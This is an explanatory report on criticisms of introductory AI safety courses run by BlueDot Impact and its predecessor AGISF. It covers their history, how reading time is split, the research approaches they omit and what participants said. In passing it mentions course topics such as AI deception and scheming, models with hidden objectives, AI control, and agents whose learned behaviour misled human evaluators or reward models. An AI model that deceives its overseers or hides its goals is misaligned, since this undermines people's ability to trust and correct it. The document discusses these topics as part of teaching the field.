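# Critiques of how introductory AI safety courses frame the field

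## The introductory courses and the four objections to them

An introductory AI safety course is a short programme of reading and discussion about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and the work that might reduce them. Each week, participants read a few papers, blog posts and articles from a set list, then discuss them in a small group, usually online, with a facilitator who knows the field well enough to answer questions and keep the discussion on track. The courses often end with a project. The best-known ones are run by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit with most of its staff in San Francisco and London. BlueDot's courses grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading list that the AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled in Cambridge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

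For many people, an introductory course is the first organised account of AI risk they encounter. Its designers must decide what the subject is, which danger comes first, and which remedies get a full session. These choices make up the course's framing, and critics object to that framing more than to any single reading.

### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 a newcomer to AI safety was usually told either to read everything on the field's main online forum or to find a researcher willing to explain it. Cambridge had a group that discussed papers and blog posts, but newcomers could not follow the discussions and left, and the regulars had to explain the same basic ideas again and again. In November 2020 Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, offered to put together a curriculum to teach newcomers the basics.

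Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried out the first version in early 2021, in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. The organisers then opened a second round to anyone online. They expected about 50 applications, got roughly 250, accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. Groups of about five met for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks that summer, after about two hours of reading each week, and participants could then spend four more weeks on an optional project.

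Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran these early rounds, and Ngo posted the syllabus on the movement's forum as *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. In August 2022 the people running the course set up their own organisation, BlueDot Impact, which they announced as a non-profit project to get more people doing informed work on some of the world's most pressing problems. When BlueDot Impact advertised its alignment course of February to April 2023, it told applicants that it had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism". The course had eight weeks of discussion and a four-week project, and took about four hours a week.

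The current starting course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, is shorter. It is free and takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. Each of its five units has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. BlueDot Impact also offers courses of 25 to 30 hours on technical safety, governance and biosecurity. The project that used to end the main course is now a separate course.

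BlueDot Impact's *About us* currently lists more than 10,000 people trained, a staff of 20, $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. The 10,000 includes people who studied biosecurity and may include people who did not finish a course. The yearly numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The organisation's timeline gives 400 participants in 2022 and 900 in 2023, but BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, from the start of 2024, gives over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses. On either count, roughly half of the 10,000 took a course in 2025 or later, after BlueDot had redesigned the original alignment course and after much of the best-known criticism was written.

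BlueDot Impact calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" in *Technical AI Safety*. The claim is promotional but plausible, partly because so many people besides BlueDot's own students use the reading lists. BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were running their own courses from its curricula, with little encouragement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports local effective altruism groups, gave organisers links to the AGISF curricula and to a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour session.

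Some campus versions stay close to the original. One American student group's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) takes most of its material from BlueDot. Students in Christchurch, New Zealand, based an eight-week course on BlueDot's materials for about nine people a week, mostly computer scientists. One organiser estimated in *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* that the work took roughly 150 hours. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that keeps the old name but has no assigned work outside the meetings. Reading lists also pass from campus to campus. The student group BASIS took the draft syllabus for its policy fellowship from Harvard's AI safety students and added to it. One designer's choice of readings can therefore reach students who have never heard of the designer. Corrections spread less reliably, because campus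 organisers don't have to update a copied list when BlueDot updates its own.

### The terms in dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. They look for problems that are large, that other people neglect, and on which extra effort would make a difference. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists helping to create the field of AI alignment research among its achievements, alongside pandemic preparedness and cheap medical supplies for poor countries. Longtermism, a view common in the movement, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If AI could shape the lives of every later generation, a longtermist has an extra reason to rank it among the most important problems.

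One can worry about AI catastrophe without being a longtermist, and BlueDot's staff have been at pains to point this out. Jones (2024), in *Why we run our AI safety courses*, set out the organisation's reasoning. By a catastrophe he means an event comparable to more than a billion human deaths, and he admits that the line is a little arbitrary. His argument then runs on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability:

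0.01 × 1,000,000,000 deaths = 10,000,000 expected deaths

A one per cent chance of an event that kills ten million people is serious even without counting distant generations. This reasoning depends on the probability, however, and Jones notes that estimates, including those of experts, range from 0.01% to 99.99%. In what follows, catastrophic risk means the possibility of an event on this scale.

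AI ethics covers research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. It differs from AI safety partly in timing, but people in AI ethics also tend to blame different causes. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) answered that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations deploying automated systems. On this account, the harms have little to do with the machine's goals, and regulators should target secrecy, lack of accountability and exploitative labour practices.

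Alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* splits this problem in two. Call what the designers want X, the goal they specify X′, and the goal the trained system ends up pursuing X″. If X′ differs from X, the designers have specified the wrong goal, which is called outer misalignment. If X″ differs from X′, training has produced a system with a different goal from the one specified, which is called inner misalignment. A company that wants accurate answers but rewards its chatbot for pleasing users has an outer misalignment problem, even if training works perfectly.

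Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its defenders argue that if this assumption might be true, researchers can start on the problem now, using existing systems. They add that even a rather different AGI would probably share techniques with current systems. Others doubt that anyone can align such systems without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Some of them work on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on goals, reasoning and agency that does not start from current machine learning.

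The term "AI safety" itself causes much of the trouble. BlueDot Impact warns its readers that many researchers use it with an unspoken focus on radically transformative AI, though an outsider would take it to mean preventing accidents. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a much broader definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this definition is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field tend to talk.

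### What the critics object to

The objection that introductory courses neglect AI ethics and present harms comes mostly from people who study those harms. On the broad definition of AI safety, a course that spends nearly all its hours on future catastrophe leaves out part of its subject. In April 2023 the effective altruism society at Edinburgh advertised a reading group on safe AGI development. The course was probably AGISF, whose designer was at OpenAI by then. In *Do better, now* (2023), a researcher on the harms of language technology replied that the students could straight away document the data they compile, including privacy risks and how they paid the people who labelled it, and publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. The researcher supported work on AI risk and asked for these steps in addition. Other critics go further and regard the focus on future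 systems as a distraction. Jones accepts that present harms are real but says they are not the primary focus of BlueDot's courses.

Scholars and journalists who look at AI safety as a community tend to make a different objection, that the courses carry the assumptions of effective altruism without opening them to debate. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread those ideas. Ranking problems by scale and neglect is a substantive choice that a student may absorb without noticing. The organisers of the 2025 student fellowship, for instance, explain their focus on catastrophic risks by saying "we think they are neglected relative to their scale", which is effective altruist reasoning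 almost word for word. A related worry is insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. The same argument also covers the sources of student groups' funding.

Critics both inside and outside the field say the courses cover too few research approaches. Inside the field, they are largely people drawn to theory, who were sorry to see agent foundations dropped from BlueDot's alignment course. Critics outside the field think technical work of any kind is not enough on its own. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate to the critical questions about AI, just as governments and companies were turning to the field for answers. A student would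 need to read quite different things to satisfy each group.

Participants, and researchers who doubt the case for AI risk, say that the courses teach as settled some assumptions that informed people dispute, such as that AGI may arrive within a decade or so, that such systems will pursue goals of their own, or that people could lose control of them. The designers would reject this description. BlueDot Impact invited its 2023 applicants to "engage, evaluate and debate" the arguments. In the follow-up curriculum he compiled in 2022, Ngo told readers that alignment research is often more speculative than research in other fields, and that they should not assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction. But BlueDot now pitches *AGI Strategy* to people who already think that the companies building AGI have no serious plan, and an invitation to debate means less when most participants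 already agree.

Some of these complaints call for opposite changes. Critics from AI ethics, and some early participants, have found the material speculative and abstract, and want more about the systems people use now. Theory-minded critics find later versions too close to ordinary machine learning, with too little about what a mind that pursues goals would be like. Both may be right, since the courses changed in between, but no single revision can please everyone. *AGI Strategy* has about 15 hours of reading and writing, so adding an evening on algorithmic discrimination would mean cutting something else. Critics who ask for another topic seldom say what they would cut.

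### What "narrow" can mean

"The course is narrow" might be a claim about its content, how facilitators teach it, who gets in, or how it affects people. Critics and defenders both switch between these claims, even though evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

The syllabus is enough to check claims about a course's content. It shows the required readings, how many minutes they take, and which positions students read from an advocate and which only from an opponent's summary. It doesn't show what happens in the discussion. Depending on their skill, facilitators can spend an hour criticising a one-sided reading or dismiss a sceptical article in two minutes. BlueDot Impact describes its sessions as a space to clarify uncertainties and debate opinions, but finding out whether they work that way would require attending them or asking people who did.

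The evidence about recruitment is different, and comes from application forms, acceptance rates and the places where organisers advertise. The organisers of the summer 2021 round promoted it through AI safety mailing lists and EA groups, among other places. For early 2023, BlueDot Impact most wanted software engineers and technical students who might go into alignment research, but expected a quarter to a half of the intake to have other backgrounds. Recruitment choices like these can affect who ends up in the field, and would matter even if the reading list were perfectly balanced.

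The effects of a course are the hardest to establish. If most people finish more worried about AI than when they began, the readings may have persuaded them, but the result may also reflect a selection effect. People who sign up are usually interested in AI risk already, and those who stay to the end and fill in the survey are probably keener still. Separating this from the influence of the course requires a comparison group, ideally applicants turned away by lottery. The summer 2021 round had many more applicants than places, so a lottery was possible in principle, but the organisers chose people by background and fit, as most course organisers would. Without a comparison group, a survey can describe graduates' views but can't show how much the framing influenced them.

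## What the reading lists contain and which research approaches they leave out

The early 2023 alignment course is a good place to start checking what the courses contain. It ran before BlueDot Impact redesigned the curriculum in 2024, and two sets of its reading times survive.

### The early 2023 course, week by week

One set comes from *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* by Reynolds, who took the course in 2021 and was leading a group by 2023. The other comes from the full course outline on the archived page for BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*.

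| Week | Title | Reynolds (minutes) | BlueDot Impact (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | 95 | 110 |
| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | 90 | 85 |
| 6 | Interpretability | 100 | 120 |
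| 7 | Governance | 80 | 94 |
| | Total | 650 | 699 |

Going by the titles, weeks 1 to 3 covered the case that advanced AI is dangerous, weeks 4 to 6 covered techniques for making it safer, and week 7 covered governance. By Reynolds's figures, these parts took 270, 300 and 80 minutes, or about 42%, 46% and 12% of the total. BlueDot's times are slightly longer, but the shares are almost the same at 41%, 45% and 13%. Neither total includes the optional introduction to machine learning or the closing material on careers.

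Some week titles are a poor guide to the readings, though. Week 2's title refers to reward misspecification (another name for outer misalignment) and instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and to gather resources and power). That suggests a week about danger, yet four of the eight main readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* are about teaching a system what people want. Two report experiments with human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and their preferences become its training signal. A video explains inverse reinforcement learning, where the system works out a goal by watching behaviour. In the fourth, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that inferring human values is too hard for methods like these to succeed. Reynolds timed whole weeks, so any division within one is rough, but if half of week 2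 is counted under techniques, the share for the case for risk drops to about 35% and the share for techniques rises to about 52%.

Week 1 is also only loosely about risk. Most of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* concerns how fast AI is improving and how far it might go. Students read an essay on the deep learning revolution and watched a talk on scaling up language models. They also read about "biological anchors", a method for forecasting when people could afford to train a neural network as large as a human brain, and about the intelligence explosion, or runaway progress once AI systems can improve AI. A student could accept nearly all of this and still doubt that the result would be dangerous. The argument for danger therefore came mostly in week 3 and half of week 2. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* covers inner misalignment, which it calls goal misgeneralisation, and how this could end in catastrophe.

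Unit 4 of BlueDot Impact's course, one of the weeks on techniques, includes two papers on prompting language models to reason in steps, which Google researchers wrote to make the models better at hard problems. The course includes them because splitting a task into pieces that a person can check is one proposal for scalable oversight, supervision that keeps working once AI is as capable as its supervisors. Ngo had listed one of the two as optional in his late 2022 version of the curriculum, as an example of pushing a model beyond its baseline abilities.

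No week was about present harms, and the individual readings hardly covered them either. The six main readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, the governance unit, are on topics such as deploying very powerful AI, why governments should monitor AI development, and how to verify agreements about large training runs. None of these or the ten optional readings has discrimination, surveillance or labour in its title. The reading most likely to cover present harms is the week 1 report *On the opportunities and risks of foundation models*, but Reynolds's notes on that week use the term "foundation models" only to explain where AI progress comes from. The course did use existing systems throughout, such as in week 5, when students read about using one language model to find another's failures, but it presented this as a technique for overseeing stronger systems later.

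A group could replace the governance unit, which made up 12% of the reading time, with a 100-minute unit on agent foundations. Reynolds's group did so, although he would have preferred governance. Its members spent about 15% of their reading time on agent foundations and none on how governments or companies should handle AI.

### The current courses

*AGI Strategy* has a different balance. The outline beside BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* gives times for the four units after the first. Unit 2, on the drivers of AI progress, takes 175 minutes. Unit 3, on pathways to harm, has 90 minutes of common material followed by four options:

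- power concentration, 50 minutes
- gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, 85 minutes
- catastrophic pandemics, 45 minutes
- critical infrastructure collapse, 85 minutes

Unit 4, on defences, takes 135 minutes. Unit 5, on starting to contribute, takes 165 without its optional parts.

Someone who picks one option therefore has between 610 and 650 minutes of timed work. Progress takes 27% to 29% of that time, harm 22% to 27%, defences 21% to 22%, and choosing and planning a contribution 25% to 27%. The 2023 course had 55 minutes on careers and projects, so the current course spends about three times as long on what participants should do next. The current course also spends 145 minutes on an intelligence explosion and whether progress will speed up further, which is more than the 135 minutes that a participant who chooses pandemics spends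 on the entire harm unit.

None of the four options has misaligned AI in its title, though misalignment took up much of the 2023 course and may well come up when participants map the threats at the start of Unit 3. The options are all named after what would happen to people, and several of these outcomes could happen with AI that does exactly what its owner wants. It's less clear whether the options cover present harms. A session on power concentration could begin with companies and governments that use AI now, or with a forecast of a future coup. Because participants can study different dangers in detail, no single percentage describes what the course's graduates have read.

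BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is a narrower course for people with a technical background. BlueDot Impact lists five areas:

- alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback
- mechanistic interpretability, which is working out what the internal parts of a trained network do
- evaluations and red-teaming, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour
- AI control, which tries to keep a system from causing harm even if its goals are bad
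- scalable oversight

Applicants should already know roughly how developers train large language models and how gradient descent optimises neural networks by adjusting them step by step to improve their score. These requirements make sense only if AI safety is mainly about neural networks, as prosaic alignment assumes.

BlueDot Impact's course covers stranger possibilities, such as a machine that conceals its goals. One participant's summary of the 2025 course has a heading for deception and scheming. In the current version, *Unit 4* includes readings on auditing language models for hidden objectives and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. However, students study concealed goals through experiments on current language models.

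### The case for teaching theory

Theory-minded critics think the reading lists leave out basic questions about what goals and agency are. They argue that the most capable future systems may not be neural networks trained by gradient descent, and that even if they are, a method that works on a model weaker than its supervisors may fail on a stronger one. Without a better account of goals and agency, they say, nobody can predict which methods will fail, and experiments on current models may never supply that account. They also expect that newcomers who have seen only such experiments will tend to choose problems that experiments can solve, so the theoretical questions will stay neglected.

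The 2023 agent foundations unit suggests what these critics would have students read. BlueDot Impact assigned a piece on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, and one on embedded agents, which must reason about a world they are part of. Another reading introduced logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The unit also went beyond pure theory, with three of its seven readings covering the incentives of learning systems, avoiding side effects, and cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems.

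Agent foundations was gradually dropped from the curriculum. In Ngo's late 2022 version, everyone read a 15-minute introduction to embedded agents and one of three short posts. Together these took 25 to 30 minutes, about 4% of the assigned time. In early 2023 the subject got 100 minutes, but only in groups that chose it over governance. By March 2024, BlueDot Impact's session plans for facilitators moved from human feedback to scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and technical governance, with no theory session between them.

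In December 2024, BlueDot Impact published a post by Adam Jones on what its October alignment course had left out. He begins with developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training and looks for distinct phases, much as biologists study the development of an embryo. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, examines the features and circuits inside a model. Jones then discusses agent foundations, which he calls "in some ways" the basic science of alignment.

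The third approach is shard theory, whose proponents reject the picture of an agent following a specified goal. They think that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, builds up many "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain contexts. Jones gives the example of a person whose hunger shard becomes active around midday. The person stops work for lunch because that has gone well before, without calculating what would best serve some overall objective. If this is right, researchers should ask how training produces each shard, and whether a system has the one correct goal matters much less. That would cast doubt on the courses' account of outer and inner misalignment, since both are mismatches between goals.

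The post also covers several other omissions:

- cooperative AI, which is about how AI systems interact with each other
- model organisms of misalignment, which are deceptive models that researchers build on purpose in order to study them
- technical moral philosophy, an admittedly vague name for research on what goals would be good for an advanced AI to have
- imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, the second of which had been among the main readings in 2023

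BlueDot Impact had given almost the same list for its June 2024 course, so these gaps were not an accident of one round.

Some of these omissions don't fit the theorists' complaint. Developmental interpretability and model organisms are experimental work on neural networks, as prosaic as anything in the course, but the eight-week course had no room for them either. BlueDot has since added some of the empirical topics, and *Technical AI Safety* now includes a reading on model organisms. Cooperative AI has a separate course, which offers BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* as optional background on ethics and governance. BlueDot does not list agent foundations or shard theory among the areas for *Technical AI Safety*.

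### Why the designers left it out

One reason for the omissions is time. Jones says that eight part-time weeks can't cover everything, which is true but would justify dropping any topic. The choice of audience explains more of the omissions. According to its page for the October 2024 round, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* was for people with machine learning experience or a technical degree who wanted to move into technical safety research, and for students seriously considering it. The page said the course was not for anyone who wanted to study "all possible AI risks and ethical concerns". Most of these applicants could begin experiments on current models fairly soon after the course, but few had the mathematics to work with logical induction.

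Ngo told his 2022 participants that agent foundations has weaker connections to existing systems than other approaches, and that researchers disagree about how relevant it is to deep learning. But the alternatives had weaknesses too. In methods such as iterated amplification, people and weak AI systems work together to train slightly stronger ones. There are better arguments that these methods would work on AGI than there are for ordinary machine learning techniques, but less evidence. Ngo wrote that no technique yet had both. The prosaic side of the syllabus was therefore also partly speculative, and the contrast between solid experiments and theory is weaker than it looks from the titles.

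The designers could also leave theory to a later course. In Ngo's follow-up curriculum, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* was a track on agent foundations with 170 minutes of main reading, nearly six times as much as the introductory version had on the subject.

One organiser of AI safety programmes was tempted to fill the gap with a separate course on conceptual alignment. Participants would meet twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once to test their own ideas on the group. The course would assume they already knew the basic case for AI risk, because progress on conceptual problems depends less on large numbers of people and it made sense to recruit those further along. Yet the organiser thought BlueDot's decision was quite reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less urgent if AGI may arrive soon. Most beginners would also gain little from a week on it, and a session goes badly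 when much of the group wonders why they are learning the material.

These are good reasons for not spending a week on agent foundations, but weaker ones for removing it altogether. Ngo needed no more than half an hour to show newcomers that some serious researchers doubt the approach behind most of the other weeks. Jones explains this well in the later post, saying that most of the course dealt with "fairly empirical research agendas", that future AI may not use similar technology, and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. But students who find a post about omitted topics were probably curious already. BlueDot also told applicants to the October 2024 course that it would give them "a rich conceptual map of the field", so beginners will assume that it covers the major approaches, even if it leaves out detail.

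### A newcomer who wanted less abstraction

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* starts from the opposite complaint. It reviews a different introduction, created by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The reviewer, an oil and gas engineer with no working experience in machine learning, had the impression from outside the field that AI safety was mostly about sudden runaway AI and abstract concepts like agency. Even prosaic research seemed to consist of rather narrow ideas that people came up with somewhat at random.

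Hendrycks's course was a pleasant surprise. It treats AI as a hazard that engineers can manage, and divides the work into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and extreme events. Monitoring means spotting hazards and inspecting models, and alignment means getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers the wider setting, such as cyberdefence and better decision-making in institutions. The course ties these to a formula:

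Risk = vulnerability × hazard exposure × hazard

The course matches alignment to hazard, monitoring to exposure, and robustness to vulnerability. With a wet floor, the hazard is the water, the exposure is how much people walk on it, and the vulnerability is how badly a fall would injure them. The reviewer liked the approach but couldn't follow the matching. For example, an alarm that detects a wet floor makes a fall less likely but doesn't make the injury any less severe. The reviewer preferred the simpler formula of probability times severity.

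Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, put his replies into the text of the review. The reviewer says that the course rightly doesn't tackle the "hard problem" directly but could buy time for solving it. Woodside answers that the course's creators reject this framing and think there are many hard problems, which people need to work on iteratively. This disagreement also underlies much of the argument about agent foundations. A week on the foundations of agency is worth including if there is one deep problem that practical techniques distract people from, but not if there are many smaller problems.

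The reviewer found drawbacks to the practical approach. Many of the robustness examples were about image classifiers, and the reviewer doubted that training on rotated images would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such techniques could offer insight into what general robustness requires. Other parts, such as cyberdefence, seemed to have little to do with AI pursuing the wrong goals. Woodside answered that someone could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly.

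The reviewer most wanted concrete accounts of how current machine learning could lead to catastrophe, and found the chapter on existential risk too superficial. Woodside said the chapter was still unfinished. A commenter argued that the course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content, and that emphasizing catastrophe heavily might put off the second group. The reviewer replied that it might then be better to drop the chapter than to keep one that mostly quoted famous people.

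The reviewer, who had at first found the field too abstract, wanted more of the argument that links techniques to catastrophe. Without that argument, a list of practical methods can look arbitrary. This is one person's reaction to a course that had been out for about a month, and the reviewer's first impression was of the field in general, not of AGISF. But it suggests that replacing theory with experiments doesn't by itself make a course easier to understand, because beginners also need to know why researchers run those experiments.

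### What counting minutes misses

The times are estimates, and the two sources for 2023 differ by 15 minutes on week 1 alone. Reynolds's list also marks some papers as suited to people with more machine learning experience, so members of the same group may have read different things.

The reading lists don't show what participants discuss. Ngo's 2022 curriculum includes a week 3 discussion prompt on the theorists' objection. He notes that most of the readings so far assume the current paradigm of deep learning, and asks whether this is reasonable and how far a future paradigm shift would undermine them. In week 7 he asks for cases in which a mathematical formalism let scientists understand something that had confused them, and whether these should make people optimistic about agent foundations. The prompts add no reading time, but Ngo told participants that they didn't need to think about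 them in advance, and facilitators short of time could skip them.

Some readings are on the list so that students can argue with them. In BlueDot Impact's 2024 alignment course, *Unit 6* had two hours of reading on mechanistic interpretability, including a long list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and an essay called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Counting the readings by topic would treat the full two hours as support for interpretability, although one of the main readings attacks most of the reasons for working on it.

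The same essay is recommended but not core reading in the 2026 reading group run by MAIA, the MIT student group. Participants should be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI, but those who do only the required reading will have to make the case against without the essay.

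## What participants reported and what course surveys measured

The most detailed account by a participant who stayed unconvinced is a 2022 essay by a data scientist in Finland. She had a master's degree in machine learning and had worked with AI for about five years, mostly on language. She also helped run the national effective altruism group, so she was sympathetic to the movement behind the course. She wanted to understand why so many effective altruists worried about AI, or to find exactly where she disagreed with them.

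### Learning to sound convinced

She started with *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Superintelligence* made her take AI risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about borrowing values from AIs that aliens might have built elsewhere in the multiverse. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, which explained the danger using examples of present-day systems such as recommendation engines. It convinced her that people could work on the problem sensibly, though it still seemed far from any method she knew. When she asked her friends what had convinced them, they most often said they had always thought AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason.

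She then took AGISF, probably in the early 2022 round. She asked for a group with at least one person from industry and didn't get one, but she didn't blame the organisers, since few of the people who introduced themselves on the course's Slack had that background. She found three participants who had known machine learning before they came to AI safety, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. Three people can't establish much, but their answers suggest how a course can fill with people already persuaded by the standard texts. The intake may be different now, as BlueDot Impact pitches *Technical AI Safety* partly to software engineers who find it hard to enter the field from industry.

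She found herself sorting the readings into "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works". She knew this wasn't a useful way to read, and wished she found the material as engaging as the others seemed to. She was quiet in the first few meetings and then talked more, and her friends in effective altruism began encouraging her to write her views down. A facilitator would probably have counted this as a success. But after each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything, and she realised she had been taking part in a mode she called "me but AI safety compatible", in which she used the field's slang, relaxed her assumptions about what future systems could do, and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. This made the conversations possible but cut her off from her own intuitions, so whatever she learned changed only the views she held in that mode.

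One participant described feeling pressure, but much of it came from outside the course, and she did not accuse the course of pressuring her. She was afraid of concluding that AI risk was unimportant, because that would mean the effective altruism movement had made a huge mistake and she might have to leave it, so becoming convinced would have been easier. A participant with no ties to effective altruism might have felt none of this pressure.

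Her university's popular online AI course argued that a superintelligent system would know we don't want the whole Earth turned into paper clips. After her reading, she could explain why that wasn't reassuring. She still had no settled opinion on AI risk, but she thought the field's focus was rather narrow and wanted more attention to other dangers from current and future systems.

### A dispute over one word

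The essay led to a small change in the curriculum. One week's notes compared ways of teaching a system what people want. They cited a 2017 experiment with human feedback by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent learned behaviour that people misjudged. The notes described this as the agent deceiving its evaluator. She objected that the evaluators had simply been bad at labelling images.

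She admitted that her complaint was partly about taste. Her better reason was that the field also uses "deception" for a system that misleads people on purpose, so a newcomer could easily confuse the two meanings. She also suspected a real difference in thinking, since someone who already sees today's trained systems as agents will readily believe they are tricking people.

Ngo replied that he had often been frustrated by how badly the alignment community explained the problem, especially to machine learning practitioners, and that he did not find either of the two books very persuasive. His default guess was that she remained unconvinced largely because she was applying unusually rigorous standards. He accepted that "deception" was ambiguous, rewrote the passage and posted both versions.

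| Subject | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 experiment | "an agent learning to deceive the human evaluator" | "an agent learning behaviour which misled the human evaluator" |
| A 2020 experiment with a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings | "an agent learning to 'deceive' its reward model" | "an agent learning behaviour which was misclassified by its reward model" |
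| Deliberate deception by current systems | Nothing | "deliberate deception is likely beyond the capabilities of current agents" |
| Training on a reward model in general | Agents "might find and be rewarded for manipulative or deceptive actions" | The method "also rewards agents for manipulative or deceptive actions" |

The new caveat about deliberate deception matters most, because someone reading the old version could have concluded that researchers had caught an AI lying to them in 2017. But the general sentence about reward models kept the word "deceptive" and became slightly more definite. Ngo also strengthened his criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, though nobody had raised that point. The old notes said the method relies heavily on assumptions about human rationality, and the new ones called those assumptions implausibly strong.

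Both versions cite the same experiments, so comparing reading lists would not have revealed the edit. The caveat is also dated, because it was about the agents of 2022 and BlueDot's current readings include work on language models with hidden objectives.

### What other participants said

Participants in the summer 2021 round made similar but much milder comments. A few told the organisers that the readings felt philosophical or abstract, and that some current machine learning problems would ground the discussion. Others valued the sessions because the group took the issues seriously and did not treat them as science fiction, which helped them feel that the concern was real. The data scientist also describes this social effect, but as a drawback, because meeting likeable people who take a danger seriously gives a newcomer a reason to do the same and makes it harder to tell how much the arguments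 contributed.

In *Thread* (May 2023), Clifford invited people who had taken the alignment course to share their reflections. Five did, including Clifford, and all found the course useful. Two wanted more of the case against AI risk. One of them had heard that a group at Stanford had added more counter-arguments to the curriculum. The other had hoped for arguments on both sides and found little of either, "so it didn't change my mind much". Clifford became much more motivated to work on the problem, mainly because the course made it more concrete, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events, since AI was constantly in the news that spring. Another participant warned that the course might begin abruptly for anyone who didn't already know the argument for existential risk.

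These comments complicate the idea that the course persuades people by omitting the other side. At least one participant found it less persuasive because it left out the debate.

BlueDot Impact interviewed people on its June 2024 alignment course, following some feedback about the sessions, to find out how they used the readings, exercises and discussions. It chose participants with different levels of technical background. It also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so everyone it interviewed had completed the main learning phase. BlueDot published the themes from the interviews but not the number of people interviewed.

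Some interviewees thought the course focused too much on near-term risks, which might mislead people about how large AI's impact could be. An equal number thought it focused too much on long-term risks, saying that near-term problems were closer and better researched and that the long-term ones sounded like science fiction. One person found the course too positive about AI and another too negative. Some wanted less theory, while one wanted a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn.

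Equal numbers of complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a course has the balance about right. There might be only two complaints from each side, and the split depends on who is still taking the course. If the people most put off by long-term risks had already left, the remaining complaints would look more even than those of the original intake.

The interviews also suggest that the discussions involve real argument. Participants said that they came to hear other perspectives, and many said a favourite activity was one in which pairs took a position on a statement and argued about it. They appreciated facilitators who challenged them, for instance by asking whether an AI company's claim was true. In a similar activity in the March 2024 course, however, participants in the groups that went through each session first "agreed probably too much", and the designers tried different statements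 during the week to get livelier discussions. The statements may have been the problem, but the same thing would happen if the participants already agreed with one another.

More recent accounts are rare. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who already knew some of the material reports that the course filled in many gaps and that the unit on mechanistic interpretability led them to change projects. Another participant, three sessions into a BlueDot course, was struck by how inevitable escalation seemed after a discussion of catastrophic scenarios.

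A microbiologist in Nigeria who took *AGI Strategy* liked its focus on incentives and institutions and its push towards action. But the microbiologist wrote that many discussions of AGI strategy assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated governance, which much of the world lacks, and that the community seemed to favour certain kinds of people and places. In the June 2024 round, some participants and a facilitator had complained that discussions of governance centred on the United States or assumed that Russia was a bad actor. Published critics of the courses mostly argue about the balance between present and future harms or between theory and experiment, and a course could balance both well and still have these faults.

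### Ratings, attendance and projects

BlueDot Impact has much better figures for its 2024 courses than for earlier ones. In its early years it did not track attendance or know whether participants were doing the readings, and it describes the self-reporting from that time as patchy. By 2024, participants were ticking off and rating each reading on the course website.

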